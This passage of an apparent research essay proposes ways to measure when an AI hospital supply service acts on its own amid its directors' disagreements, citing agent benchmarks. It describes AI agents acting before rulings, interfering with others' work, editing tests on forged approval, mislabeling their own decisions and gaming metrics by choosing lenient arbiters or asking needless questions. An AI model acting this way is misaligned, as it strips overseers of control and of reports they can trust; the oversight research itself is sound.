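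The size of the effect depends on the model. With the later Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap shrank to 0.05 in the consultancy and almost vanished in the sepsis task, but it stayed at 0.14 in the news task. Shen and colleagues found no similar gap in two GPT models, one of which scored low on ethics even as a single agent. Only one person rated each proposal, so we can't tell from the study how much human raters would agree. Even if newer models lose fewer instructions, the record should cover the whole service, because that is what the principals direct.

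### Data that companies could already collect

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for companies that use AI to develop AI, and several could supply parts of the record. One is a staff survey on high-stakes decisions, such as launching a training run. Staff report whether AI produced the options, supplied the analysis or made recommendations that people adopted largely unchanged, and what oversight there was. Chan and colleagues suggest building the questions into the sign-off for each major decision. In the hospital group, the survey could reveal a purchase that the finance director formally approved but the service in effect chose.

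Chan and colleagues also propose permission lists, which set out what AI systems may do and how much human review each action needs. Such a list would fill much of the field for instructions in force and help distinguish discretion the service was given from discretion it took. But they caution that documented permissions may not match practice, since managers may grant exceptions easily or approve requests without really checking them. An evaluator should therefore compare the list with what the service actually did.

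They use "oversight gap" to mean the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. For the supply service, a rough measure would be the number of disputes that need a ruling minus the number the board has time to hear. If 60 disputes need a ruling in June and the board hears 20, the other 40 will stay unresolved however well the service behaves.

None of the 14 metrics records whether the people in charge disagreed. The principals' positions would have to be new data.

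### When the service labels its own decisions

If the service fills in its own record, it can mark the dispute over the antifungal drug as settled, and the decision is then no longer counted in the conflict rate. This can happen without any intent to deceive, for example if the finance director writes "let's see what the board says" and the service reads that as consent.

Buyl and colleagues' results show that a model can look more compliant when it is assessed against its own judgments. They used GPT-4o to decide which response each principle favored, then measured how often different judges went against a consensus of the principles. Human annotators did so in 14% to 29% of cases, and two other leading models, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in 7% to 16%. GPT-4o did so in under 1%, which they attribute to its being compared with its own labels. A supply service that decides what its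 directors wanted and then reports whether it complied would probably look just as obedient.

Labels should therefore come from outside the organization. People could label the most important decisions and an independent model could label the rest, much as Anthropic already scores agents' tool calls automatically. In *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), AI judges and human annotators graded 117 records of agents' work. Their average agreement (alpha) was 0.73 on one part of the data and 0.67 on the other, which is high enough for tentative conclusions, though the judges were grading the quality of the work, not looking for disputes.

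The outside labeller should read the directors' original messages before seeing the service's summary of them. A model may also be biased toward whichever statement comes first. Buyl and colleagues swapped the order of the responses to check for this, and excluded the 0.7% to 3% of cases where the order affected the answer. The hospital group could send such cases to a person. Shen and colleagues averaged grades from seven models by different providers, to limit the effect of any one model's bias toward its own kind of output.

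An outside labeller still needs accurate evidence of what the principals wanted. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, calls for logs of why an AI system let one principle override another, so that outsiders can review the choice. These logs are useful, but the service writes them, so they can't establish what a director wanted. The directors should state their own positions, with dates, in a file that the service can read but not edit. The service could then mark a dispute as settled only by pointing to a director's withdrawal or a board ruling in that file. Keeping the file would take the directors time, so the group might require it only for disputes above, say, $10,000. A director could also abuse the file by objecting to everything, which would inflate the conflict rate.

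Random audits can find disputed decisions that the service mislabeled as undisputed. Chan and colleagues suggest checking randomly selected AI outputs for defects, and the same approach works here. Suppose the service labels 950 decisions in a month as undisputed and 30 of those labels are wrong. An auditor who checks 60 of the 950 at random has about an 86% chance of finding at least one wrong label. If only 5 are wrong, the chance is about 28%, so audits are better at detecting frequent mislabeling than isolated errors.

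The auditor should choose the sample after the month ends and should not draw it only from the service's log, since the service may have left decisions out. Supplier invoices will show purchases missing from the log but not offers the service allowed to lapse, so the auditor should also pick some of the directors' requests at random and find out what happened to each.

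## The share of decisions taken under unresolved disagreement

The unresolved-conflict share is easier to interpret when split into two rates. Suppose the supply service faces N decisions in a month. The principals disagree over C of them, and the service takes A of those before any ruling. The share is A/N, which is the product of the two rates:

A/N = (C/N) × (A/C)

The conflict rate (C/N) depends mainly on the principals, while the act-without-ruling rate (A/C) depends mainly on the service. Neither C nor A includes choices that no instruction covers, because the default-fill rate counts those.

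C has to include disputes that the board settles before the service acts. If the log kept only disputes that were still open when the service acted, A would equal C and the act-without-ruling rate would be 100% every month. Each question should also count in the month it opened, even if the service acts on it later. If 100 disputes arise in July, and by July 31 the service has acted before a ruling on 15 of them and 10 are still open, July's final rate could be between 15% and 25%.

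### Three months compared

| Month | Decisions | In dispute | Taken before a ruling | Conflict rate | Act-without-ruling rate | Unresolved-conflict share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| August | 1,000 | 250 | 50 | 25% | 20% | 5% |
| September | 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 10% | 50% | 5% |

August and September have the same share for different reasons. In August the principals disagreed two and a half times as often as in July, and the service still acted alone in one dispute out of five. The principals could bring the share down by arguing less or by giving the board more time to rule. In September they disagreed no more than in July, but the service acted alone in half of the disputes. Only September's figures point to a change in how the service behaves, and the share alone would not reveal it, because it rose in August and stayed the same in September.

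Both rates can change at once. If October had a conflict rate of 25% and an act-without-ruling rate of 50%, the share would be 12.5%, or 6.25 times July's. Each rate would have grown 2.5-fold (2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25), so the two would have contributed equally to the increase.

The mix of disputes may have changed by September, so that needs checking before anyone blames the service for the rise. Suppose 20 of July's 100 disputes were urgent, and the service acted before a ruling on 16 of those (80%) and on 4 of the 80 routine ones (5%). If 60 of September's 100 disputes were urgent, the same rates would give 48 urgent and 2 routine decisions before a ruling, or 50 in total. The overall rate would have risen from 20% to 50% even though the service treated each kind of dispute exactly as before.

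Some decisions in A may fall under granted discretion, such as purchases under an agreed rule for interim stock. The monthly report should show these on a separate line, since only the rest count as taken discretion.

### Whose answer counts as a ruling

The act-without-ruling rate depends heavily on what counts as a ruling. Say the service asked the medical director before 30 of September's 50 decisions, and the medical director, who had wanted those purchases all along, said yes each time. If these answers count as rulings, A falls from 50 to 20 and September looks just like July, even though asking changed neither what the service bought nor when.

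One party's consent can't settle a dispute unless the mandate gives that party the final decision on the subject. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on AI assistants whose work affects people besides their user, raises two questions about approvals: whether an approval is valid for the principal concerned, and whether the resulting action stays within the authorized scope. The medical director's approval fails on the first question. A board ruling in favor of two months' stock would fail on the second if the service then bought six months' worth.

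A service that sides with whichever director is more senior has also acted without a ruling. Yang and colleagues gave each simulated user in their tests an authority level from 1 to 10 and had the higher level prevail, but they call this fixed hierarchy "a benchmark parameter, not a recommendation". In deployment, they want authority to come from an explicit policy that others can audit, and users to be able to contest the assistant's decision.

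A case is harder to judge when several people may validly rule on it. In the protocol that Qian and colleagues designed, participants with the owner role and designated arbiters can resolve a conflict until someone escalates it. After that, only an arbiter or the person who received the escalation can. This narrows the choice of who rules but may not remove it. Suppose the board lets either its chair or its deputy chair rule between meetings, and that the chair approves 50% of disputed purchases and the deputy 90%. A service that sends all 40 of a month's disputed purchases to the deputy gets about 36 approvals, compared with about 28 if it had divided them evenly at random. Every ruling is valid and the act-without-ruling rate is zero, yet the service has in effect decided about eight purchases by choosing whom to ask.

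A rota would stop this, as would a clerk who assigns disputes without the service's involvement. Where neither exists, the evaluator can compare how often each arbiter approves with how many disputes the service sends to each. The evaluator also needs to check the request. If it sets out the medical director's reasons in full but mentions the finance director's ban only briefly, the board may rule while knowing little about the dispute.

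### Variants that a simple count misses

Counting decisions gives an order for a box of gloves the same weight as one for a six-month drug reserve. Suppose the service commits $5 million in a month and takes 20 decisions before a ruling, each worth $1,000. Its unresolved-conflict share by value is 0.4%. If one of the 20 is instead worth $181,000, their total value rises from $20,000 to $200,000 and the share by value rises to 4%, while the share by count stays at 2%. The decomposition still works if dollars replace decisions in all three terms. But a single large order can dominate a month, so the share by value should accompany the share by count rather than replace it.

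Dollar figures also leave out the risk to patients, as they do when used to measure how far apart two directors are. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026), which weights each party's standing by its stake in the outcome, requires a study to defend both its scale of stakes and its rule for who counts as affected. Otherwise researchers end up basing both choices on whatever data is convenient, which for the supply service is price.

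Irreversible actions should be counted separately, because a later ruling cannot undo them. A practical test is whether anyone could still cancel the action for free when the board next met. The two-month antifungal order fails this test because free cancellation ended seven hours before the meeting. Someone other than the service should apply the test, since an agent may understate the effects of its own actions. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tasks that needed a resource another program was already using. One agent described suspending the other program's work as "less destructive", and another treated deleting a live lock file as routine cleanup. These were individual cases, and the researchers did not estimate how common such descriptions are.

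How long the service waits before acting helps show whether it is being patient or hasty. In the antifungal dispute, the supplier's offer ended 77.5 hours after the service sent its request to the board, and the service waited 29 of those hours, or about 38%. If that percentage falls over several months for similar disputes, the service is becoming less willing to wait.

Waiting time depends on the people as well. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that compete for one person's attention, and the best time for an agent to ask depends on that person's availability and the other agents' needs. How often a service acts before a ruling also depends on how quickly the board answers. A service that always waits two days will rarely act first if the board answers in one day, but almost always will if the board takes four. The log should therefore record the board's response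 times alongside the service's waiting times.

Some systems fix the waiting time in advance. Under the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), an agent can send a person a question with a default answer, which applies if the person doesn't respond in time. If the board chose the waiting time and the default, a purchase made when time runs out falls within the discretion it granted. But a service that sets them itself could ask on a Sunday morning, allow one hour, and make the purchase without an answer.

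Inaction can also favor one side. Letting the supplier's offer lapse, for example, favors the finance director. Pandey (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, tested agents whose stored notes about a user contradicted a written procedure, with no indication of which took priority. In scenarios where the procedure required an action that the notes forbade, Pandey scored doing nothing as following the notes. Lapsed offers already count as decisions, but the log should also show which side each one favored. If 12 of July's 20 decisions before a ruling were lapses, all favoring the finance director, the service was taking sides while appearing cautious. Lapses should be counted separately when the service had asked the board in good time, because the board caused the delay.

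A service can also keep its act-without-ruling rate low by asking about everything. *DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) contains 2,400 cases built from sources such as accident investigations and emergency-management records, each labelled according to whether an agent should comply, refuse or escalate. Across eight models, single agents escalated 3.8% of the cases that didn't call for it. When three specialist agents advised the one that decided, it escalated 28.3% of them, and overall accuracy fell from 59.1% to 55.5%. All three specialists were told to look for reasons against complying, so the result may reflect that design more than teamwork in general. Counting the undisputed questions the supply service sends to the board would provide a similar check. Needless referrals also take up time the board needs for real disputes, which can push the act-without-ruling rate back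 up.

### How AI agents behave when instructions conflict

Tests of AI agents provide evidence about the act-without-ruling rate but not about the conflict rate, because test designers choose how often conflict occurs. The tests differ in whether the agent has a rule for resolving conflict.

The figure closest to an act-without-ruling rate comes from ClashBench (Xie et al., September 2026), which tested 17 models on 268 cases through three software frameworks. In one case, an agent had to book a room for a client meeting, but the only suitable room was reserved for a team's regular meeting. The researchers held that an agent that couldn't avoid the clash should explain it and let the user decide. In 65.6% of the runs where the agent reported the conflict, it interfered with the other task before the user had decided, and in 19.4% it stopped and left the decision to the user. Adding an instruction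 to avoid affecting existing work reduced deliberate interference across all runs by only about 7 percentage points.

This case differs considerably from a dispute between two directors, because the team that held the room was not the agent's principal and the software never required approval before an action. The study does show that reporting a conflict is different from waiting for an answer, so an evaluator who counts the service's messages to the board as evidence of restraint could be badly wrong. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 541 cases of contradictory notes about a person and found that the models recognized the contradictions more reliably than they asked the question that would have resolved them.

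Many agents don't mention the conflict. *Position, Role or Label?*, from October 2026, tested 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on a benchmark called WhoWins and scored 1,887,356 replies. When two instructions conflicted, at most 2.92% of the replies that followed one of them flagged the conflict or hedged. The count relies on keyword patterns, so it may miss unusual phrasing. It also excludes replies that followed neither instruction, which would include any where the agent stopped to ask. The percentage therefore shows how rarely models acknowledge a conflict when they act, but gives little information about how often they decline to act.

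In the same study, the order of the instructions had a large effect on which one the models followed. When both were in one message, 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either instruction followed the first, depending on the model and whether it reasoned before answering. When they were in separate messages, 23% to 63% did. If one of the supply service's agents summarizes the directors' emails for another, the order in which the summary lists them might therefore determine whose instruction the service carries out. The size of the effect in a working service is unknown, because most of the test instructions were single lines about routine software tasks and the study included no proprietary models.

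Pandey's experiment, also posted in October 2026, is closer to the two directors' situation because neither source of instructions outranked the other. Three open-weight models completed 1,383 runs across 52 scenarios. They stopped to ask in 5.9% of runs and named the conflict while acting in 5.1%. In the other 89% they disclosed nothing, again as measured by counting set phrases. When Pandey added a sentence giving the written procedures precedence, one model, GPT-OSS-20B, carried out 90% of the forbidden actions, up from 28%. A general tie-break for the supply service could have a similar side effect. If the board wrote "the latest instruction wins" to settle disputes over glove orders, the service might also apply it to a ban on an expensive and irreversible purchase.

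Other tests tell models whose instructions take priority and measure whether they comply. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave each instruction a rank, with up to 12 ranks in a task. The best of 13 models passed 42.7% of the 853 tasks, and GPT-5.4 passed 39.4%. A model passed a task only if it satisfied every instruction that took priority, so these scores don't mean that models usually followed the wrong instruction. A model that handled each of six instructions correctly 87% of the time would pass only about 43% of such tasks. The study dates from April 2026, and models released since then may score much higher.

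Even a perfect score on this benchmark would be little evidence of how a model handles conflicting instructions from directors of equal rank. The prompt includes a rule that the later instruction wins a tie, but conflicting instructions always had different ranks, so the models never had to use it.

Yang and colleagues' multi-user benchmark, which first appeared in April 2026, also ranks the users. Conflict between users made it harder to choose between requests and also lowered the quality of the work. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out instructions with 94.2% accuracy when users' requests were compatible and 86.8% when they conflicted. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 86% to 62%, and GLM-5.3 only from 94.2% to 91.2%. The supply service may therefore also make more ordinary mistakes in a month with many disputes.

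An agent that doesn't go ahead may stop quietly or escalate, and a count of actions alone doesn't distinguish the two. *The Troy Moment* (Zhang, September 2026) separates them. Each of its seven software-repair tasks included a test that no correct repair could pass, and the agent had orders not to edit the tests. It could persist with the repair, ask for clarification, escalate to a person, refuse or stop. Under strict instructions, Claude Fable 5.1 escalated in all 6 valid runs without added social pressure. When a different prompt told it to stop if it found a flawed test, it escalated in none of 7 runs. Claude never edited a test under either prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol escalated in only 1 of 7 runs under the strict instructions, and it also made no forbidden edits in those runs.

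If the supply service stops quietly instead of escalating, the board may never learn that it has something to decide, and the service's act-without-ruling rate stays at zero until the supplier's offer lapses. The log should therefore record, for every dispute, whether the service persisted, stopped or escalated. Zhang's results suggest that the wording of the service's instructions can shift it from one of these responses to another, although the counts are very small.

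Zhang also tried a forged ruling, a message claiming that a principal had authorized the edit that the standing instructions still prohibited. Fable made no edits in these runs. Sol made none with a restricted set of tools, but edited the tests in 2 of 7 runs with a full command line. A log based on the agent's own account of its authorization might have recorded those two edits as approved, which is another reason to take rulings only from the file that the service cannot edit.

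None of these studies followed an organization over time, so they cannot show whether an act-without-ruling rate would rise as its principals disagreed more. They do show that changing the software around a model can cause sudden changes unrelated to the principals. Xie and colleagues ran the same models on the same cases through two software frameworks. The decision whether to interfere differed in 17.9% of the comparisons, even though the frameworks' average rates were only 1.5 percentage points apart. If the hospital group changes the software around its model in September, the service may start to handle certain disputes differently that month. The log should therefore record the model and software versions for each decision.

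## Gaps filled by the AI's own default

Some gaps, the choices that no principal's instructions cover, come from disputes. Principals who can't agree may settle for vague wording or say nothing, much as Langbein expects of divided politicians. Suppose the finance director wants a one-month reserve of critical drugs and the medical director wants six months. Unable to agree, they withdraw both figures and sign an instruction to hold "an appropriate reserve". The conflict rate no longer counts this dispute, because the instructions on file no longer conflict, but the service still has to choose the number of months itself.

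An evaluator who tracked only the unresolved-conflict share would see an improvement, even though the directors agree no more than before. The default-fill rate is the fraction of gaps the AI fills with its own choice without asking. It covers the decisions the unresolved-conflict share no longer counts.

The exact wording of the instructions determines whether there is a gap. If both directors had kept their figures on file, the disagreement would still be unresolved. If they had told the service to choose any reserve between one and six months, they would have granted it the discretion. The evaluator can test for a gap by showing the instructions to two people outside the service and asking what reserve the instructions require. If neither can say, or their answers differ, there is a gap.

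Gaps also arise when the directors forget a case, such as public holidays in delivery rules written for weekdays, or when something new happens, such as a regulator licensing a new drug. The log should record the origin of each gap. Labeling a gap "conflict" requires dated evidence, such as an earlier dispute on the same subject or a draft from which the directors deleted a figure.

### Four responses

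When the service meets a gap, it can ask a principal and wait for the answer, wait without asking, refuse the task, or act on its own default. If it asks but acts before the answer arrives, that should count as a default, because the question had no effect on the choice. Waiting until only one vial size is left on sale should also count as a default.

Suppose the service meets 40 gaps in May. It asks about 6, leaves 3 open, refuses 1 and fills the other 30 by default, so its default-fill rate is 30/40, or 75%. The number of gaps also matters. If the service makes 1,000 decisions in the month, defaults account for 3% of them. With 80 gaps and the same rate, they would account for 6%.

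### What becomes of a default

Two measures track the defaults after the service has acted. The ratified fraction is the share of defaults that the competent principals later approve. The standing-practice fraction is the share that the service uses again without anyone's approval.

| May's gaps | Number | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| All gaps | 40 | |
| Filled by default | 30 | Default-fill rate: 30/40 = 75% |
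| Ratified | 12 | Ratified fraction: 12/30 = 40% |
| Not ratified, reused in June | 10 | Standing-practice fraction: 10/30 = 33% |
| Not ratified, not reused | 8 | |

The 10 reused defaults are the most worrying, because each works as a rule that no principal made. A ratified default can also become such a rule if the service reuses it, since ratification covers only the original choice. The log should show whether the principals approved one order or a rule for later orders. The example assumes that the service reused a ratified default only where the principals had approved a rule.

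Reuse can also make the default-fill rate look lower than it is. Suppose June brings 40 gaps, 10 of which repeat questions from May, and the service again fills 30 by default, including all 10 repeats. If it logs the repeats as "covered by existing practice", the record shows 30 gaps and 20 defaults, and the rate appears to fall from 75% to 67%. To prevent this, the log should accept an instruction only if the entry names the principal who gave it.

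Principals can't ratify a default they don't know about. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang et al., 2026) compared how 18 models handled 86 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip. Most GPT and Claude models stated the assumptions they made, while Qwen and Google models more often left them unstated. The models' descriptions of their usual behavior matched their most common behavior on only about half of the 23 traits studied. An evaluator should therefore look for unstated defaults in the service's actions and not rely on the service to report them.

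Approval after the fact may also be a habit. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic report that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission prompts. If the hospital group's board approves nearly everything, a high ratified fraction is weak evidence that the service chose well. The evaluator could include a few defaults that the board should reject, clearly mark them as tests in a sealed file, and see whether the board rejects them.

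The timing of the review matters because later work may depend on the default. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of coding agents given a series of requests, found that an agent failed the next request far more often when building on a broken assumption. Once the mistake was repaired, later work was as reliable as if the mistake had never happened. Rare mistaken rejections did little harm, with the rejection of one correct piece of work in ten lowering completion by at most 2 percentage points. This suggests that the board should review important defaults before the service reuses them, even if it sometimes rejects a good one.

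### How often agents guess

The most detailed evidence on how agents fill gaps comes from UnderSpecBench, a benchmark Ji and colleagues published in July 2026. It has 69 families of software maintenance tasks, such as deleting old files or rolling back a release, drawn from documented incidents, known vulnerabilities and the behavior of real tools. Each family has 32 versions of the instruction, making 2,208 prompts. The versions combine four levels of clarity about the intended action, four levels of certainty about its target, and two levels of potential damage. The clearest versions name one object, while the vaguest use phrases such as "the old one" that fit several.

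The software environment and the correct action stayed the same across all 32 versions, so differences in behavior came from the wording. No one confirmed the agents' actions during the runs. A program compared the environment before and after each run to check whether the agent had changed the wrong object or done more than the task required.

Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of model and harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Depending on the combination, the agent crossed at least one of these boundaries in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted. The agents often stopped without acting, so the share of all runs was lower, at 27.0% to 46.3%.

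Uncertainty about the target did the most harm. When the instruction named the target exactly, the agents did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs where they acted. With the vaguest targets, they did so in only 8.6%, and in 75.1% they changed something the user hadn't meant. The agents still acted on the vaguest instructions in 36.4% to 81.3% of runs, which is the closest the study comes to measuring how often an AI fills a gap with its own default.

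The harness affected how often an agent asked questions. Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs under its maker's own harness, Codex, but in 10.5% under another, OpenCode. Under OpenCode it acted more often (57.5% of runs versus about 48%) and stopped more often at a plan or a trial run (25.7% versus 18.6%). Ji and colleagues suspect that the Codex harness makes asking easier by offering it as a separate tool, though they didn't test this.

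A product change could therefore change the supply service's default-fill rate, just as it can change the act-without-ruling rate, even if the model stays the same. Running the service on the same invented gaps before and after switching the harness would show how much of the change comes from the software.

These agents each served one user, and the experimenters created the gaps, so the results don't show how an agent handles a gap left by principals who disagree. Some of the models were also well behind the best available by late 2026.

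*Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, October 2025) found similar behavior in agents that operate a desktop computer. The study tested nine models on 30 tasks with missing or ambiguous details. In one, the user asked the agent to run a script that tidies a folder, but the folder held two scripts. Agents often chose by name without reading the contents, and the script they ran deleted every file. On average, the models set out to act on an unfounded assumption in 74.0% of the tasks and carried the action through in 42.6%. The researchers had refined the tasks to bring out such behavior, so the rates would probably be lower in ordinary work.

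Llama-3.2-11B, a small model, made unfounded assumptions in 76.6% of the tasks but completed the action in only 16.6%, mostly because it wasn't capable enough. A default-fill rate that counts only completed actions may therefore rise when the supply service moves to a stronger model, even if the new model is no more inclined to guess. Logging failed attempts as well would reveal this.

Telling models to pause and reflect before each step reduced blind pursuit but did not eliminate it. Across all 90 tasks in the study, which also covered harmful contexts and impossible goals, the rate fell from 63.3% to 21.1% for Claude Opus 4 and from 84.4% to 44.4% for GPT-4.1.

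A default can also look well founded. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from questions to three research agents. The answers met the users' original needs less well, but the agents' cited sources supported their claims about as often. The agents' searches drew less on the user's words and more on what the models had learned in training. The supply service might likewise justify a three-month reserve with sound pharmacy guidelines that neither director had in mind.

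### What answers would recover

The service would not benefit equally from every answer if it asked more often. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested five models under four harnesses on 48 tasks. Each task had one complete version and six in which either the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. Each combination was run three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the task and kept to its constraints, including any that the instruction left out.

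Nobody answered the agents' questions. The study instead estimated what answers would have achieved by replacing the result of each run that contained a question:

J′ = (1 − C)J + CF

Here C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't, J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and F is the success rate of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. The average of J′ is the estimated success rate if the agent's questions were answered. This estimate assumes that the answer supplies everything missing and that the agent then works as well as if it had had that information from the start.

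| Information missing | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Succeeded | Asked | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

With complete instructions, the agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs. Answers would have raised success by about 24 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only about 3 when the constraints were missing. The second gain was small because the agents asked too rarely, probably because a missing restriction, unlike a missing goal, doesn't stop the work. Answers about constraints can still be useful, since the estimated success rate with answers was 64.8% among the few runs in which an agent asked when constraints were missing.

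The finding that agents broke unstated constraints is the most relevant to gaps that come from conflict, although those agents were not disobeying anyone. Two directors who can't agree on a spending limit may leave it out of the instructions, and the service can keep buying without it. An evaluator should therefore search the instructions for missing limits rather than wait for the service to ask about them.

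AM-Bench also compared agents under four harnesses. Under NullClaw, agents asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% under the other three. With NullClaw excluded, results varied more between models than between harnesses. So some software changes will move the default-fill rate a lot and others very little.

### Questions that change nothing

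A service could lower its default-fill rate by asking questions that don't help. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking about an arrival deadline would help the agent choose, while asking which airline the traveler prefers would only reveal something about the traveler.

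One paper defines the value of a question as g(h, z) = Q(h, z) − V(h), where h is the conversation so far, Q is the expected result if the agent first asks about z, and V is the expected result if it carries on as it otherwise would. To estimate g, the researchers ran the agent from the same point with and without the question, and used the results to train a small model, Qwen3-4B. The value depends on the agent as well as the question, because an agent that ignores or misuses the answer gains nothing from it.

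The trained model was also better at noticing that information was missing than at obtaining it. On one test, it judged correctly whether a request lacked information 84% of the time, but its questions recovered only 68% of the missing details, weighted by importance.

Larger and newer models have the same difficulty. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao et al., 2026) gave nine agents web tasks from simulated users, who phrased the requests in their own words and often left out requirements. Only 24% of the agents' 609 questions concerned something the user had left out. When GPT-6 Astra had to ask at least one question before acting, its average completion on these requests went from 43.4% to 42.1%. On tasks such as sending an email or booking a stay, where the original request was complete, the forced question cut completion from 58.3% to 47.2%, because the simulated user answered with new constraints.

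A target for the default-fill rate could therefore do harm if it led the service to ask unnecessary questions. When a dispute has left the gap, a director asked alone may just repeat their old position, so the service should ask both directors or the board. Before sending a question, the service could write down what it would do after each likely answer. If the action is the same every time, the question isn't worth sending, and the evaluator can count how many such questions the service sends anyway.

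### Filling gaps as part of the job

One objection to the default-fill rate is that a useful agent should fill gaps, and the rules that OpenAI and Anthropic publish support this objection. Asking questions also has drawbacks. In *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026), a study of agents that set up engineering design problems, permission to ask corrected all six of one model's remaining misreadings but also led to 45 questions about briefs that were already complete. Limiting the agent to questions about items it had marked as assumptions removed the needless questions but also lost three correct results.

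The objection is right about small gaps, so the measure should count only gaps whose stakes exceed a threshold the principals state in advance. For the supply service, a gap might count if the choice commits more than $5,000, affects a patient's treatment, or can't be reversed before the board next meets. Changes to general settings should count regardless of cost. Raising the default reorder quantity for every hospital costs nothing at the time but affects every later order. In UnderSpecBench, agents exceeded the task's scope in 14% to 38% of runs when the work concerned a single bounded object, but in 60% and 77% of runs in the two categories that involved shared controls, such as traffic routing.

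The service probably won't apply such a level on its own. The agents in UnderSpecBench acted almost as often when a mistake could have spread and been irreversible (64.0% of runs) as when it would have stayed contained (65.5%). Repeated small defaults should also be added together, because 200 orders of $500 from a supplier that nobody chose total $100,000.

It also helps to compare gaps by origin. If the service is merely being useful, it should treat a gap left by a dispute much like any other gap with similar stakes and urgency. Suppose May's 40 gaps divide as follows:

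| Gaps | Number | Filled by default | Default-fill rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the stated level | 24 | 22 | 92% |
| Above it, from conflict | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| Above it, from oversight or novelty | 8 | 2 | 25% |

The overall rate of 75% doesn't show the difference between the last two rows. The service usually asks about important gaps that nobody foresaw, but it usually decides for itself when the directors have failed to agree. Eight gaps of each kind are too few to be sure of this difference, because chance alone would produce one at least this large about 13% of the time (Fisher's exact test). If the same rates held for three months, giving 18 of 24 against 6 of 24, that probability would fall to about 0.1%.

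Even a firm difference might result from how the principals behave rather than from the service. If the directors answer nine out of ten questions about new drugs but only two out of ten about the reserve they quarrelled over, the service may have stopped asking about the reserve because it seldom got a reply. The log should therefore break down the principals' replies and response times by the origin of the gap.

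## The link between measured conflict and autonomous action

An evaluator has to compare many months to find out whether the service acts alone more often when its principals disagree more. This is usually done with a regression, which fits a straight line to pairs of figures.

For each month and each domain of work, such as drug reserves or equipment repairs, the evaluator needs two figures. A is the percentage of decisions that the service took without prior approval. K is the average conflict grade of the domain's decisions, from 0 (the principals want the same thing) to 2 (no option is acceptable to all of them). The line is

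A = a + bK + e

where a is a starting level that differs between domains, e is whatever the line fails to explain, and b is the slope. A slope of 5 means that a domain's rate of unapproved action is 5 percentage points higher when its average conflict grade is one point higher.

Approval can cover a single order or come from a standing permission such as a price limit, so orders within granted limits don't count towards A. In a dispute, only a ruling counts as approval.

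### Why a steeper slope is the warning sign

A positive slope is normal. The board must rule on disputed decisions, which takes longer than getting a director's signature, so the service will more often reach a deadline without a ruling. A slope that gets steeper over time is the warning sign.

Suppose that from January to June the service acts without approval on 5% of undisputed decisions, 10% of decisions at grade 1 and 15% of decisions at grade 2. From July to December the rate for undisputed decisions stays at 5%, but the rates for grades 1 and 2 rise to 13% and 21%. The last row of the table shows an alternative July to December, in which a software update raises the rate by 3 percentage points for all decisions.

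| Period | Quiet month (average grade 0.3) | Contentious month (average grade 0.6) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June | 6.5% | 8.0% | 5 |
| July to December, bolder in disputes | 7.4% | 9.8% | 8 |
| July to December, bolder everywhere | 9.5% | 11.0% | 5 |

The act-without-ruling rate would rise in both versions of the second half, but the slope would rise only in the first version, because the slope uses undisputed decisions as a comparison group. A service that acts without a ruling more often on disputed and undisputed decisions alike may still need attention, but the principals' disagreements are not the cause.

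### Keeping the two figures independent

The unresolved-conflict share can't replace A in this regression because it counts only actions taken under disagreement, so it rises with disagreement by definition. In the earlier example, the share rose from July to August only because disputes became more common. A line through those two months has a slope of 0.2, which is the act-without-ruling rate.

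The two figures should also come from separate records. Conflict grades should come from the file where the directors state their positions, and approvals from the system where the directors and the board sign them. If the service logs both, one misread email can make a disputed, unapproved purchase look undisputed and approved. In months when this happens often, both figures fall, and the regression shows a link caused by logging errors.

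Human labellers can create the same problem. A labeller who knows that the service bought a drug without approval may look harder for a disagreement about it. Labellers should therefore see the directors' messages but not what the service did.

### Emergencies that coincide with quarrels

Even when the measures of conflict and autonomous action come from separate records, a third factor may raise both. A drug shortage, for example, can set the directors arguing about money and also force the service to buy quickly.

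In this example, the service acts without approval on 8% of decisions in ordinary months and 20% in emergency months, regardless of how much the directors disagree. Every month has the same number of decisions. Over a year, the six low-conflict months include one emergency month, and the six high-conflict months include four.

| | Ordinary months | Emergency months | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low conflict | 5 months at 8% | 1 month at 20% | 10% |
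| High conflict | 2 months at 8% | 4 months at 20% | 16% |

The 6-percentage-point gap between the averages comes entirely from the number of emergencies, because there is no difference within each column. An evaluator who looked only at the averages would mistake the gap for evidence that the service exploits disagreement.

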